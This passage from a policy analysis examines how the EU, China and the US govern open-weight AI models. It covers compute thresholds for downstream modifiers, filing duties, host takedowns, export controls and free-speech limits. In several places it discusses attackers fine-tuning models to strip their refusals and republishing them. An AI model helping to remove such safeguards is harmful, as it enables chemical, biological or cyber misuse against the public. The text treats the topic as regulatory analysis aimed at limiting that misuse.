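In the EU, anyone who changes a released model and passes it on or puts it into service (a "downstream modifier") can become a provider with duties of their own. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes such a change when the modifier uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

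Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 42 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that takes about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier would become a provider above:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An attacker might fine-tune the model on 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. That would take:

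6 × 200 billion × 300 million = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The attacker could repeat the harmful fine-tuning about 46,000 times before reaching the threshold for becoming a new provider. If a rented chip costs a hypothetical $4 an hour and runs at 35 per cent of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the fine-tuning costs about $460 and a modification that reaches the threshold costs about $21 million.

Modifiers who don't know how much compute the developer used can apply a fallback threshold, which Freshfields gives as a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. For the model in the example, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still more than 9,000 times the attacker's compute.

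The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider, and it expects modifiers to cross it only in exceptional circumstances. That is reasonable for most of them, since a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts should not have to assess whether it could help with a pathogen. A modifier that does cross the threshold normally has to document only the change and the data used for it. But if the model is a systemic-risk model, that modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

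However, compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. The law firm DLA Piper has seen organisations fine-tune open-weight models with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute, and quickly get materially different capabilities. It concludes that a "significant change" could occur well below the one-third threshold. The guidelines are not binding and each case is assessed individually, so the Commission could argue that someone who removes the refusals from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result has significantly changed its systemic risk. But that would surprise modifiers who had relied on the threshold.

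A better solution would be a separate trigger for anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model after deliberately removing its safeguards. It would not affect researchers who keep such a version private, as OpenAI did with its modified version of gpt-oss. The trigger would not catch anonymous uploaders, but it would give the AI Office clear grounds to ask a hosting site to remove the files they upload.

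The original developer remains responsible for its own later versions. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third test applies only to downstream actors, so anything the developer adds is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer does not become the provider of a version that someone else has modified, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to consider fine-tuning attacks before they release a systemic-risk model.

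### Filing duties for public services in China

China regulates the companies that offer a model to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that downloads a DeepSeek model and builds a public chatbot on it is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Services that only call a model someone else has already filed can register through a simpler process with the administration's local offices.

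Under TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, companies building on another developer's model had to use one already filed with regulators. Chinese regulators can therefore influence which downloaded models reach the Chinese public, even though they can't control the downloads.

The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover a factory that runs a model for its own staff, a university laboratory, a service sold only abroad, or a person running a copy on a home computer. A developer that published weights but offered no service would arguably be outside the Measures too, although DeepSeek and Alibaba both run public services and have to file for those.

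The filing requirement is a poor defence against chemical, biological or cyber misuse because it targets the wrong people. A company that wants millions of Chinese customers has good reason to keep its chatbot from explaining nerve agents, and would probably do so without filing. An extortion gang can use a model without offering it to the public, so it would not have to file. The assessments also concentrate on political content, so a company could pass one without anyone measuring how well its model can hack.

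### Hosting sites as a control point

Most people get open weights from a hosting site, so these sites are the most obvious place to intervene after release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines suggest that hosts adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for evidence of misuse and report what they find. They also advise developers to ask their distribution channels to do this monitoring, maintain a way to learn of incidents, and work with hosts to counter versions intended to increase misuse. Hosts are not legally required to follow any of these recommendations.

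In its *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), Hugging Face distinguished between access to a model's weights and how widely the model is available. A host has a lot of influence over availability, because it can delete a file, drop it from search results, or make users identify themselves before downloading. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTube creator had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board, but copies remained available elsewhere.

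Removal works best when it is fast. Suppose people download a modified model 1,000 times a day. If the host deletes it after two days, 2,000 copies are in circulation, compared with 30,000 if it takes a month. The most determined attackers may well be among the first to download it, because they know what they are looking for. But with fast removal, fewer casual users will find the model, and fewer people will have a copy to upload again. Anyone who uploads it again can use a smaller host, a file-sharing network or a site in another country, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

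The largest model host may soon change owners. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Huang promised that it would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and would not require Nvidia's chips. He also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but did not explain when the site would refuse or remove a model.

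Nvidia could afford to test more. A one-hour automated check of all 3 million models, at a hypothetical $4 each, would cost $12 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the purchase price. The largest models would cost much more to test, but most of the others are too weak to need testing. A sensible host would concentrate its testing on copies of the strongest models, especially those that uploaders advertise as never refusing requests.

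Nvidia profits when people run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls it the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. In July both companies signed an industry letter against broad restrictions on open weights, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. The signatories acknowledged that developers have less control over a model after release and asked for targeted safeguards instead. A good example of such a safeguard would be a published removal policy, with figures on how many models Hugging Face takes down and why.

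The purchase would also put the main distribution point for open models, including Chinese ones, under a large American company that needs Washington's permission to export its chips. The US government could then influence Hugging Face's policies informally. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) predicted that competition authorities in the US and Europe would examine the deal, though they would be concerned with the chip market, not misuse.

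### Export rules stop at publication

Export controls are a government's main tool for keeping a technology away from people abroad. US rules, however, generally exempt software and technology once anyone can obtain and freely share them. A Harvard Law Review blog essay cites this exception, section 734.7 of the export regulations, as a possible defence even for a widely used closed model.

The Biden administration kept the exception when it introduced controls on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It did not cover published weights, although a model's licence could affect whether it counted as published. A company might therefore have found it easier to publish its weights than to send them to one foreign customer, as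 under China's proposed controls.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Kratsios, the White House science director, spoke out against export controls on open-weight models in August 2025. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the government was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

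The same month, it imposed a much stricter control on two closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

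The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says it is novel to treat access to a model as an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that export rules were built for discrete transfers, such as sending a file, and fit a continuously available service awkwardly. Publishing weights looks more like a discrete transfer, but the rules exempt it. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic was still running the models. If Anthropic had published the weights a week earlier, the order would not have affected copies already downloaded.

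*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis in the law and security publication Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of published weights. The clearest chokepoint is before publication, when one company has the only copies. Another is the cloud companies that run a model for customers, since they have accounts and payment records. Chips are a third, but controlling them does less to prevent misuse. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer's next large training run, but an attacker can run Mistral Large 4 on eight processors.

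The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* is more sceptical, arguing that officials enforce export controls by tracking serial numbers and visiting sites, and that a cloud model offers nothing comparable. A downloaded file is even harder to control, because there is no account to close. An article in Just Security adds that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check their users' identities, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home.

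Some American proposals target foreign models. Another Lawfare article mentions making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions are "on the table". Liability would probably make American hosts delete the files. Criminals could still download the models from hosts abroad, while companies that obey the law would lose access.

### Are weights speech?

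An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are particularly suspicious of rules that block speech before it is published. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that weights are also information that researchers study and discuss.

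The comparison between weights and source code has limits, because people write and read source code, but nobody writes weights by hand or learns much by reading them. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something, and courts have let the government restrict code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, although it agreed that the program was speech. A rule based on a model's tested ability to build cyberattacks could be defended in a similar way, but a rule based on the opinions a model expresses would be much harder to defend.

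Courts can block publication on national security grounds, but they rarely do, and their orders can quickly become pointless. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, suggests what these protections might be. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. An agency reviewing weights might, for example, get 30 days to test a model and then need a judge's approval to keep blocking its release.

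That would conflict with the case for withholding models, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If an agency had 30 days to decide and the test results were uncertain, it would probably have to allow the release. A law that only required developers to test their models and publish the results would be easier to defend, because developers would still decide whether to release the model.

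### Foreign developers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A free model counts if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and under the guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository is one way of placing it on the market. A Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download can therefore have duties under the Act even if it has no office in Europe.

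A developer can avoid this by explicitly excluding the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a European company then builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models that process images similarly gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Excluding the EU in a licence shifts legal responsibility but doesn't prevent people there from downloading the model.

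EU enforcement depends on how much business the developer has to lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there, so a fine or a ban on its products would hurt its business. A small laboratory with no European customers could ignore the Commission. If its model is open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold, the laboratory doesn't even need a representative in the EU for the Commission to contact.

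The Commission then has to work through companies it can reach. It can warn European businesses against a model and ask hosts to remove it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let users report illegal content. This might include a model the Commission had ordered off the market, though nobody appears to have tested this. These measures would discourage a bank or hospital from using the model, but not an attacker.

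### When restraint by one bloc helps

Restricting the release of domestic open-weight models may seem futile if people can download foreign ones. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would steer the world towards Chinese models. By contrast, a Lawfare article calls it one of the fallacies of US policy to believe that America cannot risk regulating AI because China will not.

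The Just Security argument is mainly about which country's models the world builds on, and it is persuasive on that point, since a university that cannot get an American model will take a Chinese one. Whether withholding a model reduces misuse depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose 100 attackers would use a new American open model and 10 would succeed. If the developer withholds it, all 100 use the best Chinese open model instead. If that model is just as good, 10 still succeed. If it is weaker and only 6 succeed, withholding prevents 4 attacks, and it keeps helping until a Chinese developer releases an equally good model.

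| Situation | Effect of restraint by one bloc on misuse |
|---|---|
| An equally dangerous open model is already public | Almost none |
| A foreign open model is public but clearly weaker at the dangerous task | Prevents some attacks until the gap closes |
| No comparable open model exists and defenders can use the time | Most useful, especially for software that can be patched quickly |
| A rival will publish within weeks and defenders can do little by then | Small, though it still shortens the period of danger |
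| The released weights would help rivals build their own models | Also slows the rivals |

The claim that restraint is useless is therefore true of most open models today, because similar models are already available. It is weakest for frontier models. Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, and a developer that published frontier weights would eliminate that delay in a day. In biology the delay matters less, unless governments use it to improve DNA screening or stockpile treatments.

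The more tightly a bloc restricts open models, the more users it will lose to foreign competitors. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce risks to an acceptable level. A few weeks of testing for the strongest models would drive away hardly any users, while a general ban would drive away many, most of whom had no harmful purpose.

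China may not publish all of its models. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and Beijing has proposed export controls that would cover the largest models. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

A government could ask a developer to withhold a dangerous model only until a comparable one is public elsewhere. The developer would then lose little to foreign competitors, and defenders would have until then to prepare. But someone independent would have to decide what counts as comparable, because a foreign model that matches the withheld one on general benchmarks may still be much worse at the one task that made the withheld model too dangerous to publish.
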